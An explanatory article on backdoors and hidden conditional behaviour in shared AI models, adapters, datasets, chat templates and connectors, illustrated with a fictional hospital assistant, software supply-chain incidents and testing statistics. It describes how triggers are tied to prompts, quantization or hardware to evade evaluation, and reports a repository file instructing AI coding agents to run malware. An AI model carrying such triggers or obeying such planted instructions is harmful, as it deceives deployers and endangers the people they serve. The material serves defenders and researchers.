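# Hidden behaviour in shared AI models, datasets and tool libraries that appears only in one deployment

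## Shared AI components and behaviour tied to one deployment

Organisations that run AI systems usually build them from parts that others made. An *upstream component* is a model, adapter, dataset, connector or code library that one party makes and others reuse. Language models are shared by publishing their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Adapters are small add-ons that specialise a model, and connectors are programs that link it to email or databases. A *deployer* is the organisation that builds a component into its own system and runs it.

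An upstream component can behave normally for nearly everyone and differently for one deployer. Sometimes this is an accident. If someone deliberately planted the different behaviour so that it appears only under a condition they chose, it is called a *backdoor*, and the condition is its *trigger*. A backdoored model may contain no extra code, only weights that produce one kind of answer when the condition holds and the usual answer when it does not.

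Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosted 3,265,679 of them on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues studied the site's download history in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) and found a new layer of intermediaries between the original developers and the users, who shrink, retrain and repackage other people's models. The share of downloads going to models that disclose their training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The descriptions that accompany models have also become shorter and are more often generated automatically, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 1.86 million models.

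### A hospital assistant, part by part

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that summarises patient records and answers clinicians' questions inside its own network. The hospital starts from a base model that a technology company trained on unpublished text and released on a public hub. The company controls the weights and the training data, while the hospital chooses which version to download.

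The hospital adds an *adapter* to the base model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, often a LoRA, that modifies a model and that people share as a separate file. A university group abroad trained this one to write discharge summaries. The group controls the adapter and its training data but cannot alter the base model.

The hospital's engineers then *fine-tune* the combined model, which means they train it further on a smaller dataset for their own use. They control the training run, but most of the examples come from a public collection of medical questions and answers whose contributors they have never met. A contributor could alter some of those examples to teach the model behaviour of their choosing, which is called *data poisoning*.

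The resulting model is expensive to run, so a contractor *quantizes* it, storing the weights at lower numerical precision. The contractor controls the settings and the output file, and the conversion tool's developers control the tool.

The contractor also packs a *chat template* into the file. A language model takes in one continuous stream of text and has no built-in way to tell who is speaking. The template is a short program that runs on every request and converts the conversation into the format the model was trained on. As is common, this contractor copied it from a stranger's repackaged version of the same base model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report that the original developers typically release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the quantized files that people run. In April 2026 they counted more than 1.8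 million files in the dominant single-file format on Hugging Face, containing 3,130 distinct templates.

The last component is a tool connector, a program that lets the model look up laboratory results and draft prescriptions. A software vendor wrote it and can change it with every update. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of public servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connectors, above 10,000.

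Seven outside parties have shaped what a doctor sees on the screen, and the hospital has contracts with two of them. The hospital controls the rest of the live system: the standing instructions, patient records, user accounts and machines.

This hospital is fictional, but a real one runs something similar. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, by Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, describes an assistant at a Brussels university hospital built on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which runs at 8-bit precision on the hospital's own server. In five months, 1,028 people used it. The software opens every prompt with the current date, the hospital's location and the clinician's name and role, then adds the patient's allergies, conditions and medications. The system is an ordinary working one, and nothing in the paper suggests tampering. Even so, much of what surrounds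 the model in use was absent when its makers tested it. These surroundings are the *deployment context*, which consists of the instructions, data, users, tools, conversion steps, hardware and date that belong to one use of a component.

Because many people handle the shared components, an attack can take effect far from where it was planted. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against AI agents (systems that act through tools) and describes this as a recurring pattern, in which an attacker inserts something into one component and it takes effect later, often in another.

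### Three kinds of trigger

The most familiar triggers are things in the component's input, such as a name, a topic or a date. The definition of a backdoor pattern from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers only this kind: a transformation or insertion applied to a data sample. Whoever planted the behaviour does not need to add anything to the prompt if the deployment already supplies the trigger. For example, a hospital's software may put the hospital's location into every request, while a test set written for the general public will seldom mention it.

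Other triggers are changes the deployer makes to the component. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) concerns models that behave normally as released and misbehave once someone quantises them. No special prompt is necessary, and an evaluation at the original precision does not test for the behaviour. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models whose hidden behaviour emerges when the deployer fine-tunes them in a standard way. Compilation, in which software reorganises a model's calculations to make them faster, can also be part of a trigger. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026), the model misbehaves only when the input contains a cue and the model is running in its optimised form. The optimising software is unmodified, so a deployer who checked it for tampering would find none.

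The third place to put a trigger is the hardware that runs the model. In theory, a model with weights $\theta$ computes a single function $F_\theta(x)$ of its input $x$. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) instead uses $F_\theta(x; h)$, where $h$ is the hardware. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add a long list affects the last digits of the sum, and different graphics processors (GPUs) add in different orders. The paper's example is a 100-by-100 grid in which every entry is 0.01. The squares of the entries should sum to exactly 1, but one Nvidia GPU gave about 0.99999994 and another about 0.99999905.

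Differences that small hardly ever change a model's answer, and when they do, the affected inputs are random. In the planted case someone has picked the input in advance and adjusted the weights so that

$$F_\theta(x; h_1) \neq F_\theta(x; h_2)$$

for that input, with everything else left as it was. Möller and colleagues did this with image classifiers. Host software can matter as well as the chip: for some of their models, dividing one GPU into virtual parts shifted the arithmetic enough to count as different hardware. The notation also stretches to the second kind of trigger, if $h$ stands for the conversion step or the execution software. Either way, a test that records only the input and the answer has left out one of the variables.

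### Malicious code in the file and behaviour in the weights

A downloaded model file can also contain code that runs as soon as someone loads it, an older danger that is easy to confuse with hidden behaviour in the model itself. Much of the trouble comes from pickle, a Python format for saving data that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has long used for weights. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a stack of instructions that the computer carries out to rebuild the saved object, and that these can include arbitrary commands. Such code attacks the host computer regardless of what the model has learned. It can, for example, steal a password before anyone has asked the model a question.

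Malware scanners look for this. The hub lists the outside functions that each pickle file calls and highlights suspicious ones, and Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that every file is scanned for malware whenever the owner changes the repository. This protection is incomplete even against malware. The security firm Trail of Bits judged in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that people who download models still have "little to no protection" against malicious files.

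These scanners cannot detect conditional behaviour learned in a model's weights, because a backdoored model, like a clean one, consists of tables of numbers and loads harmlessly. A file format that holds only numbers prevents the load-time attack but does not remove the learned behaviour. Microsoft also distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which it treats as a familiar malware problem, from poisoning the model itself. NIST concludes that scanning files helps with some supply-chain risks but that poisoned models require new methods.

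A chat template is program text that a person can read, but an altered one need not run any forbidden command on the host. It can add instructions to the model's input when a cue appears, without changing the weights. Fogel and colleagues found that their altered templates passed all the automated scans on Hugging Face. Connectors and code libraries are ordinary software, so a hidden condition can be written into them as ordinary code, as attackers on software packages have long known.

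### Why a condition alone proves little

Language models are supposed to react to cues. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models for a benchmark, point out that a model given the words "Respond Spanish:" before a text will answer in Spanish. The mechanism is much like a backdoor's, but the behaviour is acceptable. The hospital's assistant should also change its answers when the patient's allergies change, and probably when a pharmacist is asking instead of a surgeon.

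A backdoor is objectionable because the deployer does not know about the condition and would not want the behaviour. The weights do not record what the deployer knows or wants, which makes it hard to find backdoors by inspecting a model. NIST cites a theoretical result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Hughes and colleagues conclude from the same difficulty that a defender has to know which bad behaviour to look for. This is probably too strong as a general rule. A defender has to assume something, but the assumption can be about how planted triggers work, as in Microsoft's scanner, which needs no prior knowledge of the behaviour. Secrecy alone does not make a trigger objectionable, because a developer may plant a hidden one as a fingerprint to recognise its own model later.

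A component can also fail in one deployment and work well elsewhere by accident. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports a check of 80 public adapters, drawn at random for two families of base model. Only 6 passed as usable with the base model the auditors had specified. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% were made for a different base model, and another 18% had weights so close to zero that they could hardly have changed anything. Many of the mismatched adapters presumably worked for the people they were made for. If a hospital attached one to the wrong version of a base model, the adapter would misbehave there while satisfying users elsewhere, which is the same pattern a backdoor would produce. The audit's failure rate isn't evidence of malice and doesn't estimate how common backdoors are.

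Bias can also cause failures in a particular deployment. For example, a model trained mostly on one country's medical records may do badly with another country's drug names. Whether a failure is accidental or planted may make no difference to the patient, but it matters a lot for testing. Ordinary bugs and biases tend to surface as tests cover more of the affected cases, whereas someone planting hidden behaviour can choose a trigger condition precisely because the usual tests will not include it.

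### What the planter must know, and what the deployer can see

An attacker can plant a backdoor with little access. The attacker in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) can rewrite a published set of weights, for instance through a hijacked publishing account, but does not see the deployer's data, prompts or outputs. An attacker who alters a chat template instead only needs to be able to publish a file.

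Targeting one deployment is harder, and the knowledge required depends on the trigger. A trigger in the text must appear in the target's prompts and rarely in anyone else's. A hospital's name is public, so the planter may need no private information. A trigger in the processing requires the planter to guess what the deployer will do. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* the planter picks the optimising software before release and has no influence afterwards. Fine-tuning seems to require less guesswork. In experiments that *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* summarises, the planter needed no advance knowledge of the deployer's data or settings. But the *attack success rate*, the share of trials with the trigger present in which the planted behaviour appears, fell significantly when the deployer's task conflicted in meaning with that behaviour. For a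 trigger in the hardware, Möller and colleagues assume the planter knows that the victim uses different devices, such as small ones for development and powerful ones for production.

A backdoor can also fail to work as its planter intended. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) considers a backdoor meant for one use of a pretrained model, such as detecting toxic comments. If the deployer instead trains the model to sort texts by topic, the backdoor's effect becomes uncertain, and strange results on the unrelated task might draw attention. A narrow trigger also doesn't confine the flaw to one deployment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) observes that every deployment of the affected weights shares the trigger, so anyone who discovers it could use it against the others. Quantized versions, adapters and offline copies may stay in service after the original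 is withdrawn.

Researchers make different assumptions about how much a deployer can inspect. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download a model can only type inputs and read outputs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) assumes that the user of an adapter has its weights, the base model's weights, the claimed task, any test inputs the user writes, and possibly a *reference model*, a version believed clean that can be compared with the suspect one. Neither paper gives the user access to the training data. The second paper's assumptions better fit a hospital with its own engineers, because the files are on its disks, while the first paper's may fit a small clinic quite well.

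| Part of the hospital's system | What the hospital can usually inspect | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Weights and published description | Training data |
| Adapter | Weights and claimed task | Training data, a clean adapter for the same task |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Every example | Who wrote each example, and why |
| Quantized file | The file, and the version from before conversion | Full knowledge of the contractor's process |
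| Chat template | The whole text | An authoritative original, if the source is a repackager |
| Tool connector | Source code, if the vendor supplies it | Advance sight of updates |

These gaps determine which defences the hospital can use. If it has an earlier or trusted version of a component, it can compare the two versions' files, internal activity or behaviour, which is called *diffing*. *Provenance*, a checkable record of who made a component, from what and by which steps, would fill in some of the right-hand column. An *attestation* is a signed statement that a given file came from a given source or build process. If the hospital has only the suspect component, it can search that component for signs of a backdoor, but it must then consider the *false positive rate*, the share of clean components that a detector wrongly flags. It can also test the finished assistant in the form, setting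 and hardware in which its clinicians will use it. This is *downstream-specific evaluation*, which an upstream supplier cannot do without the hospital's records, instructions and machines.

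## Incidents in software packages, AI tools and model hubs

Attackers hid targeted behaviour in shared software years before language models became shared components. In the best-documented cases, investigators took the code apart and found the condition that triggered the hidden behaviour. The public record also shows roughly how many people received the code and how someone eventually noticed it. The incidents involving AI tools are newer and, so far, cruder.

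### Code written for chosen targets

In 2018 event-stream was a popular JavaScript library for handling streams of data, distributed through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Its author owned 422 packages and had not released a new version of this one for about two years. When a stranger offered to help, the author gave them the right to publish it. According to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), the new maintainer made event-stream depend on a small package called flatmap-stream on 9 September, when that package was still harmless. A new version of flatmap-stream released on 5 October contained malicious code, and anyone who installed the affected release of event-stream after that downloaded the code automatically.

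The attacker had encrypted the harmful code so that it would unlock in only one project, a Bitcoin wallet called Copay. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the code acted only when a Copay developer built a release of the app, and once inside the app it stole keys only from customers who held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. Despite this narrow target, the code reached a large part of the JavaScript world. Snyk counts 8 million downloads and 3,931 other packages that depended on event-stream, though downloads overstate the number of people involved because build servers fetch the same packages repeatedly.

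Between June and November 2018, the attackers behind ShadowHammer used ASUS's own servers to distribute an altered version of Live Update, the program that ASUS preinstalls on its computers to fetch updates. They had several hundred targets. The altered program compared each computer's MAC addresses, which identify its network adapters, with a built-in list of the targets' addresses. If it found a match, it downloaded further code. Otherwise, it only left behind a small file of dates.

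Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reports that more than 57,000 of the security firm's customers had installed the altered program, and estimates that the worldwide total may exceed a million. Kaspersky extracted just over 600 distinct addresses from the copies it collected. If the total was about a million, those addresses amount to about 0.06% of recipients, though uncollected copies may have contained other lists.

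Some of the listed MAC addresses were not unique. One belonged to a virtual network adapter that has the same address for every user of a certain version of VMware, a program for running one computer inside another. According to a later technical report by Kaspersky (2019), the attackers also required the address of the machine's real network card so that they would not infect strangers by mistake. Outsiders cannot normally look up a MAC address, so the attackers presumably had information about their victims' machines before they built the list. A planter who uses a hospital's name as the trigger needs much less information.

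### Code that left the choice of victim for later

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Updates to Orion released between March and June 2020 contained a backdoor that investigators named SUNBURST. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the updates. SolarWinds estimates in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the attackers went on to hack fewer than 100 of these customers through the backdoor. The company had an interest in reporting a small number, and it based the estimate on a sample of network records, but SecurityWeek reports a similar US government count of roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

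SUNBURST had several conditions for running, most of which concerned where it should not run. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020) found in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* that it waited about two weeks after installation before doing anything. It stopped if the computer did not belong to an organisation's network, or if the network's name contained "test" or one of several labels that appear to refer to SolarWinds' internal laboratories. It also paused while certain analysis tools were running. A vendor who closely monitored the update on a lab machine for a week would have seen only an ordinary Orion update.

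Once past these checks, the backdoor sent the organisation's network name to a server the attackers controlled. The attackers could then activate it, leave it waiting or disable it permanently. Because they selected targets this way, SUNBURST contained no target list, and an analyst with a complete copy could learn which environments it avoided but not whom the attackers wanted. ShadowHammer samples did contain a list, so an analyst could recover the addresses and work out something about the targets.

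The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools found on nearly every Linux system, depended on a change made by people outside the XZ project. OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins, does not itself use the XZ compression library. However, several Linux distributions (packaged versions of the operating system) modify OpenSSH so that it can report to the system's service manager, and this modification brings in the library. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) lists Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora among the distributions that did this, and Arch, Gentoo and NixOS among those that did not.

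Freund (2024), the engineer who discovered the backdoor, reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that it depended on checks both when the library was compiled and when it ran. During compilation, the build script inserted the harmful code only for one common type of processor and only as part of building a Debian or Red Hat-style package. Freund thought the packaging condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. When the library ran, it checked for signs that it was inside the real login program, started in the usual way, with no debugging tools attached.

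In a reply to Freund's message, Patrakov (2024) reported one more condition, based on preliminary findings by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda. The backdoor would run a command only if the command was signed with one particular secret key, held by whoever planted the backdoor. Everyone else who tried to log in got the normal response, so even a tester who knew exactly where the backdoor was and had the code could not have triggered it.

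The XZ backdoor therefore let whoever held the key enter any server that ran the affected versions. It reached few servers because Freund found it within weeks and most distributions had put the new versions only into pre-release editions. Red Hat reports that it affected a very limited set of systems and that there was no evidence of further tampering on them. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) describes finding copies of the backdoor that survived the clean-up in public Docker images, which are ready-made packages of software that others build on. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the firm found 35 such images, some of which had inherited the backdoor from the images they were built on.

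### Checks that the altered components passed

In three of these four cases, someone who read only the public source code would have missed at least part of the backdoor. In event-stream, the attacker put the harmful code in a compressed file inside the published package, while the copy on GitHub looked harmless. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* notes that npm did not require the two to match. In XZ, Freund found that one part of the backdoor was only in the release archives that distributions download, not in the project's repository. The rest was in the repository, disguised as damaged sample files for tests, though no test in the first affected version used them. At SolarWinds, the attackers left the source code unchanged and inserted SUNBURST automatically each time the company's build system compiled Orion. They had rehearsed this in October 2019, months before the first harmful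 release.

ShadowHammer got past signature checks because the altered ASUS program carried a valid digital signature, made with certificates that had signed at least 3,000 legitimate ASUS files. SolarWinds' altered plugin also had a genuine signature. A signature confirms which key signed a file, and in both cases the attackers got their code signed with the vendor's key.

A check can also miss malware by examining the wrong copy of the software. After Kaspersky reported the problem, ASUS supplied an archive of all its Live Update releases since the beginning of 2018. None of them contained the malware, because the altered files had never been part of ASUS's own records. Months earlier, in June 2018, Reddit users had discussed a strange update message from ASUS. Their suspicion was quite possibly correct, but when one of them uploaded an updater to VirusTotal, a site that runs files through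 many antivirus programs, it was not one of the altered files. Kaspersky guesses that the user had uploaded the installed program instead of the update it had received.

The two open-source projects also had no effective way to vet contributors. The new maintainer of event-stream made harmless improvements for a few days before adding the malicious dependency. The person or group behind the XZ backdoor, using the name "Jia Tan", contributed diligently for more than two years before adding it, so a maintainer who checked that record would have had good reason to trust them.

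### How people discovered the backdoors

None of these discoveries came from a test that happened to meet the condition. Mostly somebody noticed a side effect.

On 29 October 2018 a developer reported that nodemon, a programming tool that used event-stream, was printing an odd warning about an outdated encryption function. The malicious code used this function to try to decrypt its harmful part in every project, which worked only in Copay, and newer versions of the JavaScript runtime gave a warning whenever the function was used. Snyk thought the code would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without that warning. Three weeks still passed before another developer suspected an attack, and npm removed the package only on 26 November.

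A GitHub user found the target by trying the public descriptions of other npm packages as possible keys until one decrypted the code. Copay first believed that no release of its app had contained the code, but npm later received confirmation that several had.

Freund also found the backdoor by chance. Logins on a pre-release Debian system were using too much processor time, taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a tool for finding memory faults was reporting errors. The person who planted the backdoor had also seen the memory errors and had published a new version with a fix. The backdoor caused the delay by searching the computer's memory for the functions it needed. When Freund first started the login program by hand, outside the usual service manager, the delay disappeared because the backdoor had detected an unusual setting. A less careful investigator might have concluded that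 the fault was somewhere else.

The SolarWinds backdoor came to light because the attackers used it against FireEye, a security firm that investigates break-ins. According to the *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021), delivered to Congress, the firm followed up an alert that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. The employee had not registered it. More than 100 FireEye staff worked on the investigation. After exhausting nearly every other lead, they took apart the entire SolarWinds platform and found the implant, SUNBURST, which had evaded detection for seven months according to Eckels and colleagues. Mandia added that the other victims did not know they had been compromised until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

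In the ShadowHammer attack, Kaspersky's researchers noticed features typical of malware in signed ASUS files at the end of January 2019, after distribution had ended. They were inspecting files, so they could find these features even though the program did nothing on most computers. Kaspersky judged that this inactivity made the abnormal behaviour almost impossible to discover.

The malicious code in event-stream and XZ was noticed because of work it did before acting, on machines the attackers were not targeting. This is a weakness of conditional malware, because its check runs on every machine, including those it does not harm. It is doubtful that models share this weakness. A model with a learned trigger performs the same sequence of multiplications for an ordinary prompt as its clean counterpart, only with different numbers, so it would not call an outdated function or take an extra half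 second to start.

These four cases are also a biased sample because they include only cases that people found. Two surfaced through minor programming faults that a more careful attacker could have avoided. The four show that targeted components can reach very large numbers of users, but they give no way to estimate how many others remain in place.

### Connectors, skills and coding tools

The first widely reported malicious connector for AI assistants, postmark-mcp, let an assistant send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its publisher had copied Postmark's own connector and put it on npm under the same name. According to the security firm Koi, fifteen versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added a line that sent the publisher a hidden copy of every email. The copying did not depend on any hidden condition. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604*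 (2025), also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

Koi's estimate of the damage should be treated with caution. The firm cites 1,500 downloads a week, assumes that a fifth of them were in active use, and arrives at about 300 organisations and between 3,000 and 15,000 stolen emails a day, which it calls a guess. It also says that teams had come to depend on the tool over months. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and that it had 1,643 downloads in total, and the vulnerability record dates from 26 September. If those dates are right, the clean and malicious versions together were public for less than two weeks, so teams can't have depended on the tool for months. Some of the downloads were probably automated as well.

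The case is still useful to deployers because it shows how quickly a test result can become outdated. A hospital's careful tests of version 1.0.15 would not have revealed the change in 1.0.16. The assistant could not have noticed the change either, since it could see only that the tool accepted an email and reported success. Koi, which sells monitoring software, says its product flagged the change in behaviour between versions. The publisher then deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove it from machines where it was already installed.

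Agent skills have had a larger and equally indiscriminate problem. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an AI agent to do a particular job. In February 2026 Koi published an audit of 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the public registry for an agent called OpenClaw. It judged 341 of them malicious and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign. These skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and told the user to install a supposed prerequisite that was really malware. Anyone who followed the instructions was a victim. Users can inspect a skill's text, so the deception depended on them not reading it critically or having an agent read it for them.

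Miasma, a worm that spread in June 2026, had something closer to a trigger. It copied itself from one victim to the next, stealing passwords and access keys. It first appeared in 32 npm packages that Red Hat publishes for its cloud services. Microsoft (2026) traced the compromise to the automated system that builds and publishes those packages. Because the attackers used the legitimate publishing process, the malicious versions carried authentic provenance signatures. Securonix (2026) reports that the packages had roughly 80,000 combined downloads a week and that the worm reached 57 more packages within two days.

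*Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes how someone used a contributor's stolen account on 5 June to change durabletask, a Microsoft code repository. The change added five files and altered no source code. Four were settings files for programming tools, including three AI coding agents, and the fifth was the malware. Copying the repository to a computer was harmless, but opening it in one of those tools ran the malware. For one of the agents, the settings file was a written instruction to run the malware, presented as a setup step.

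The attack did not require anyone to install anything, although defences against malicious packages had concentrated on installation. It depended on the deployment context, specifically which program opened the folder, so a person who looked at the repository on the web or in a plain text editor would have been safe. This condition selected for a habit that a very large number of developers share and did not single out a company. The worm also spread indiscriminately. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* describes it using stolen credentials to copy itself into any repository its victim could change.

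GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories within 105 seconds on 5 June, but nobody has shown that the attack was contained in that time. Some coverage misreads the number as a count of infected repositories. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* does so in its title, although it quotes a Microsoft spokesperson saying that the company had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated. Kurmi's analysis documents one malicious change in one repository. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, which first listed the 73, called the connection with the worm circumstantial at the time.

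Disabling the repositories also stopped other organisations' build systems from working. One of the repositories held a component that those systems fetch by name each time they run, so companies that had never been infected could not deploy their software.

### Targeted, delayed and indiscriminate cases

These incidents differ a good deal in how narrowly the harm was targeted, though journalists tend to describe them all as backdoors or supply-chain attacks.

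| Case | Who was exposed to the harmful behaviour | How narrowly it was aimed |
|---|---|---|
| event-stream | Users of the Copay wallet with large balances | One product |
| ShadowHammer | Computers on lists of just over 600 known addresses | A fixed list of targets |
| SolarWinds | About 100 organisations, out of up to 18,000 that downloaded it | Attackers chose after delivery |
| XZ Utils | Any server with the affected login program | Open to whoever held the key |
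| postmark-mcp | Everyone who installed version 1.0.16 | Delayed, then indiscriminate |
| ClawHub skills | Anyone who followed the instructions | Indiscriminate |
| Miasma | Anyone who installed an affected package or opened an affected repository in certain tools | Indiscriminate |

Strictly speaking, only event-stream was tied to a single deployment. ShadowHammer and SolarWinds were targeted in the sense that matters to deployers, because nearly all recipients could run the component without harm and honestly report no problems. XZ is harder to classify. Its conditions served more to hide it from investigators than to select a victim, but the key's holder could have attacked one server and left all others alone.

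None of the AI incidents was targeted. This may be because the people behind them wanted credentials or email in bulk, and a condition that spared most victims would have reduced how much they collected. The people behind the targeted software attacks wanted a few high-value wallets or access to specific organisations. Mandia concluded that FireEye's attackers worked for a state and said they sought specific information and specific people. If targeted attacks through AI components appear, they seem most likely to come from attackers like these.

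### What scans of model hubs count

The incident record for model hubs consists mainly of scan results. Protect AI, a security firm that scans Hugging Face in partnership with the site, reported in April 2025 that it had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It had flagged 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues across 51,700 models, which would be a little under 4% of the repositories if each model had its own repository.

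That figure may include harmless files, because a scanner can flag a file for calling a function that could run commands on the computer, and developers sometimes save models this way for innocent reasons. In February 2024, JFrog, another security firm, tried to exclude false positives and counted about 100 models that contained working harmful code. Most were in PyTorch's format, which relies on pickle. Code in one model gave a remote machine control of any computer that loaded the model. The remote address belonged to a Korean research network, so the person responsible may have been a researcher running an experiment.

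Scanners also miss some of the malicious code they are designed to detect. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face with malicious code in their pickle files. The files were packed in an unusual way, and the hub's scanner had not flagged them as unsafe.

Nearly all publicly described finds are load-time code of this sort. Such scanners cannot detect behaviour learned in the weights, so the scans of 4.47 million versions provide a fair amount of evidence about malware on the hub but almost none about learned backdoors.

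### No confirmed case in model weights

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone planting a targeted backdoor in a model's weights and using it against a real deployer. Researchers have uploaded altered models to show that this is possible. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon and otherwise answer normally, then put it on Hugging Face under a name resembling the original developer's. Mithril disclosed the edit itself. In tests, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned certain political subjects, but the tests do not establish that anyone planned this.

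How much the absence of a confirmed case tells us depends on how likely people would be to notice one. Suppose that $k$ such backdoors were in use, and that each independently had a probability $d$ of being discovered and made public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be

$$(1-d)^k$$

With ten backdoors and a discovery rate of one in two, the chance that none would be discovered is about 0.1%, so an absence of reports would be strong evidence that there were not ten. With a discovery rate of one in twenty, the chance is about 60%, and the same absence would be weak evidence. Nobody has measured the discovery rate $d$, but there are reasons to think it is low. A learned backdoor would lack the side effects that exposed event-stream and XZ, and its harm would take the form of a bad answer, which language models also give without a backdoor. If the hospital's assistant recommended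 a wrong dose for one patient, the staff would probably record an ordinary error, because nearly all such mistakes are ordinary errors.

A more reassuring argument is that attackers have had better options. Malicious code in a model file works as soon as somebody loads it. A trigger in the weights has to survive whatever the deployer does to the model, and it has no effect until the right input arrives. Even then, the model can only act through the tools it has been given. Malicious code is clearly the better choice for someone who wants quick money, and the incidents so far fit that. The argument is weaker for a patient attacker with one target, and it becomes weaker as deployers give their models access to email and files and let them run commands.

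The lack of confirmed cases suggests that learned backdoors are not already causing widespread, obvious damage, but it is very weak evidence against the existence of backdoors built to act rarely and in one place.

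## What a finite test can rule out

A backdoor that acts rarely is hard to catch by testing, and a short calculation shows how hard. Suppose a tester draws cases at random, and a share $p$ of such cases meets the trigger. Assume for now that the planted behaviour appears whenever the trigger is present and that the tester recognises it. A single test misses the trigger with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability

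$$(1-p)^n$$

If one test case in a million triggers the backdoor, a tester who runs 100,000 cases still has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3 million cases. If 5% of cases trigger the backdoor, 59 tests give a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. If no test case can trigger it, the tester will never find the backdoor, however many cases they run.

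Zero is a realistic value, since the trigger may be a conversion step or a type of hardware that the tests do not include.

The formula also overstates what a test set can find if the cases resemble each other. It counts a thousand rewordings of one question about blood pressure as a thousand tests. If the trigger is a different topic, all of them will miss it, and the tester will learn little more than from asking one question.

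### Triggers that work only some of the time

Planted behaviour does not always appear when its trigger does. If the attack success rate is $a$, a random test exposes the backdoor with probability $pa$, and the chance of missing it in all $n$ tests rises to

$$(1-pa)^n$$

If the trigger that 5% of cases meet works only half the time, the same 59 tests miss it about 22% of the time, and the tester needs 119 for a 95% chance of detecting it. If it works 10% of the time, the tester needs 598. If reviewers notice only half of the bad answers, the number of tests roughly doubles again. This matters in a hospital, where reviewers can overlook a slightly wrong dose much more easily than an insult.

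Running each prompt several times helps only if the prompt meets the trigger. Ten runs of a single random prompt have about a 5% chance of exposing the half-reliable backdoor, because the prompt has only a 5% chance of meeting the trigger. Running ten different random prompts once each raises the chance of exposing it to about 22%.

### Zero failures and the rule of three

Testers usually face the problem from the other side. They have seen no failures and want to know how common failures could still be. Let $q$ be the share of test cases on which the component fails, and look for the value at which a clean run of $n$ tests would have a probability of only 5%:

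$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-q) \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-q) \approx -q$ for small $q$. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After $n$ tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one in 1,000.

"Confident" here means that if the true rate had been above one in 1,000, fewer than 5% of such test runs would have come out clean. It does not mean that the component has a 95% chance of being free of backdoors. An assistant that answers 1,000 questions a day could satisfy the bound and still fail nearly once a day.

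More importantly, the bound holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the cases. Suppose the 3,000 questions came from a set written for the general public and none of them mentions the hospital. The rule of three then limits the failure rate on questions of that kind. But none of the tests would include a trigger based on the hospital's location, which would be present every time the hospital used the system. The failure rate could therefore be zero in testing and near 100% in the hospital. Increasing $n$ would not reveal the difference, but a few tests inside the hospital's own system probably would.

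Researchers have tried to improve on plain sampling for language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) starts from the problem that, when a behaviour is much rarer than one in $n$, the tester almost always counts zero cases and cannot tell a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sampling budget more efficiently. Guided by the model's internal activity, it periodically moves effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the failure of interest.

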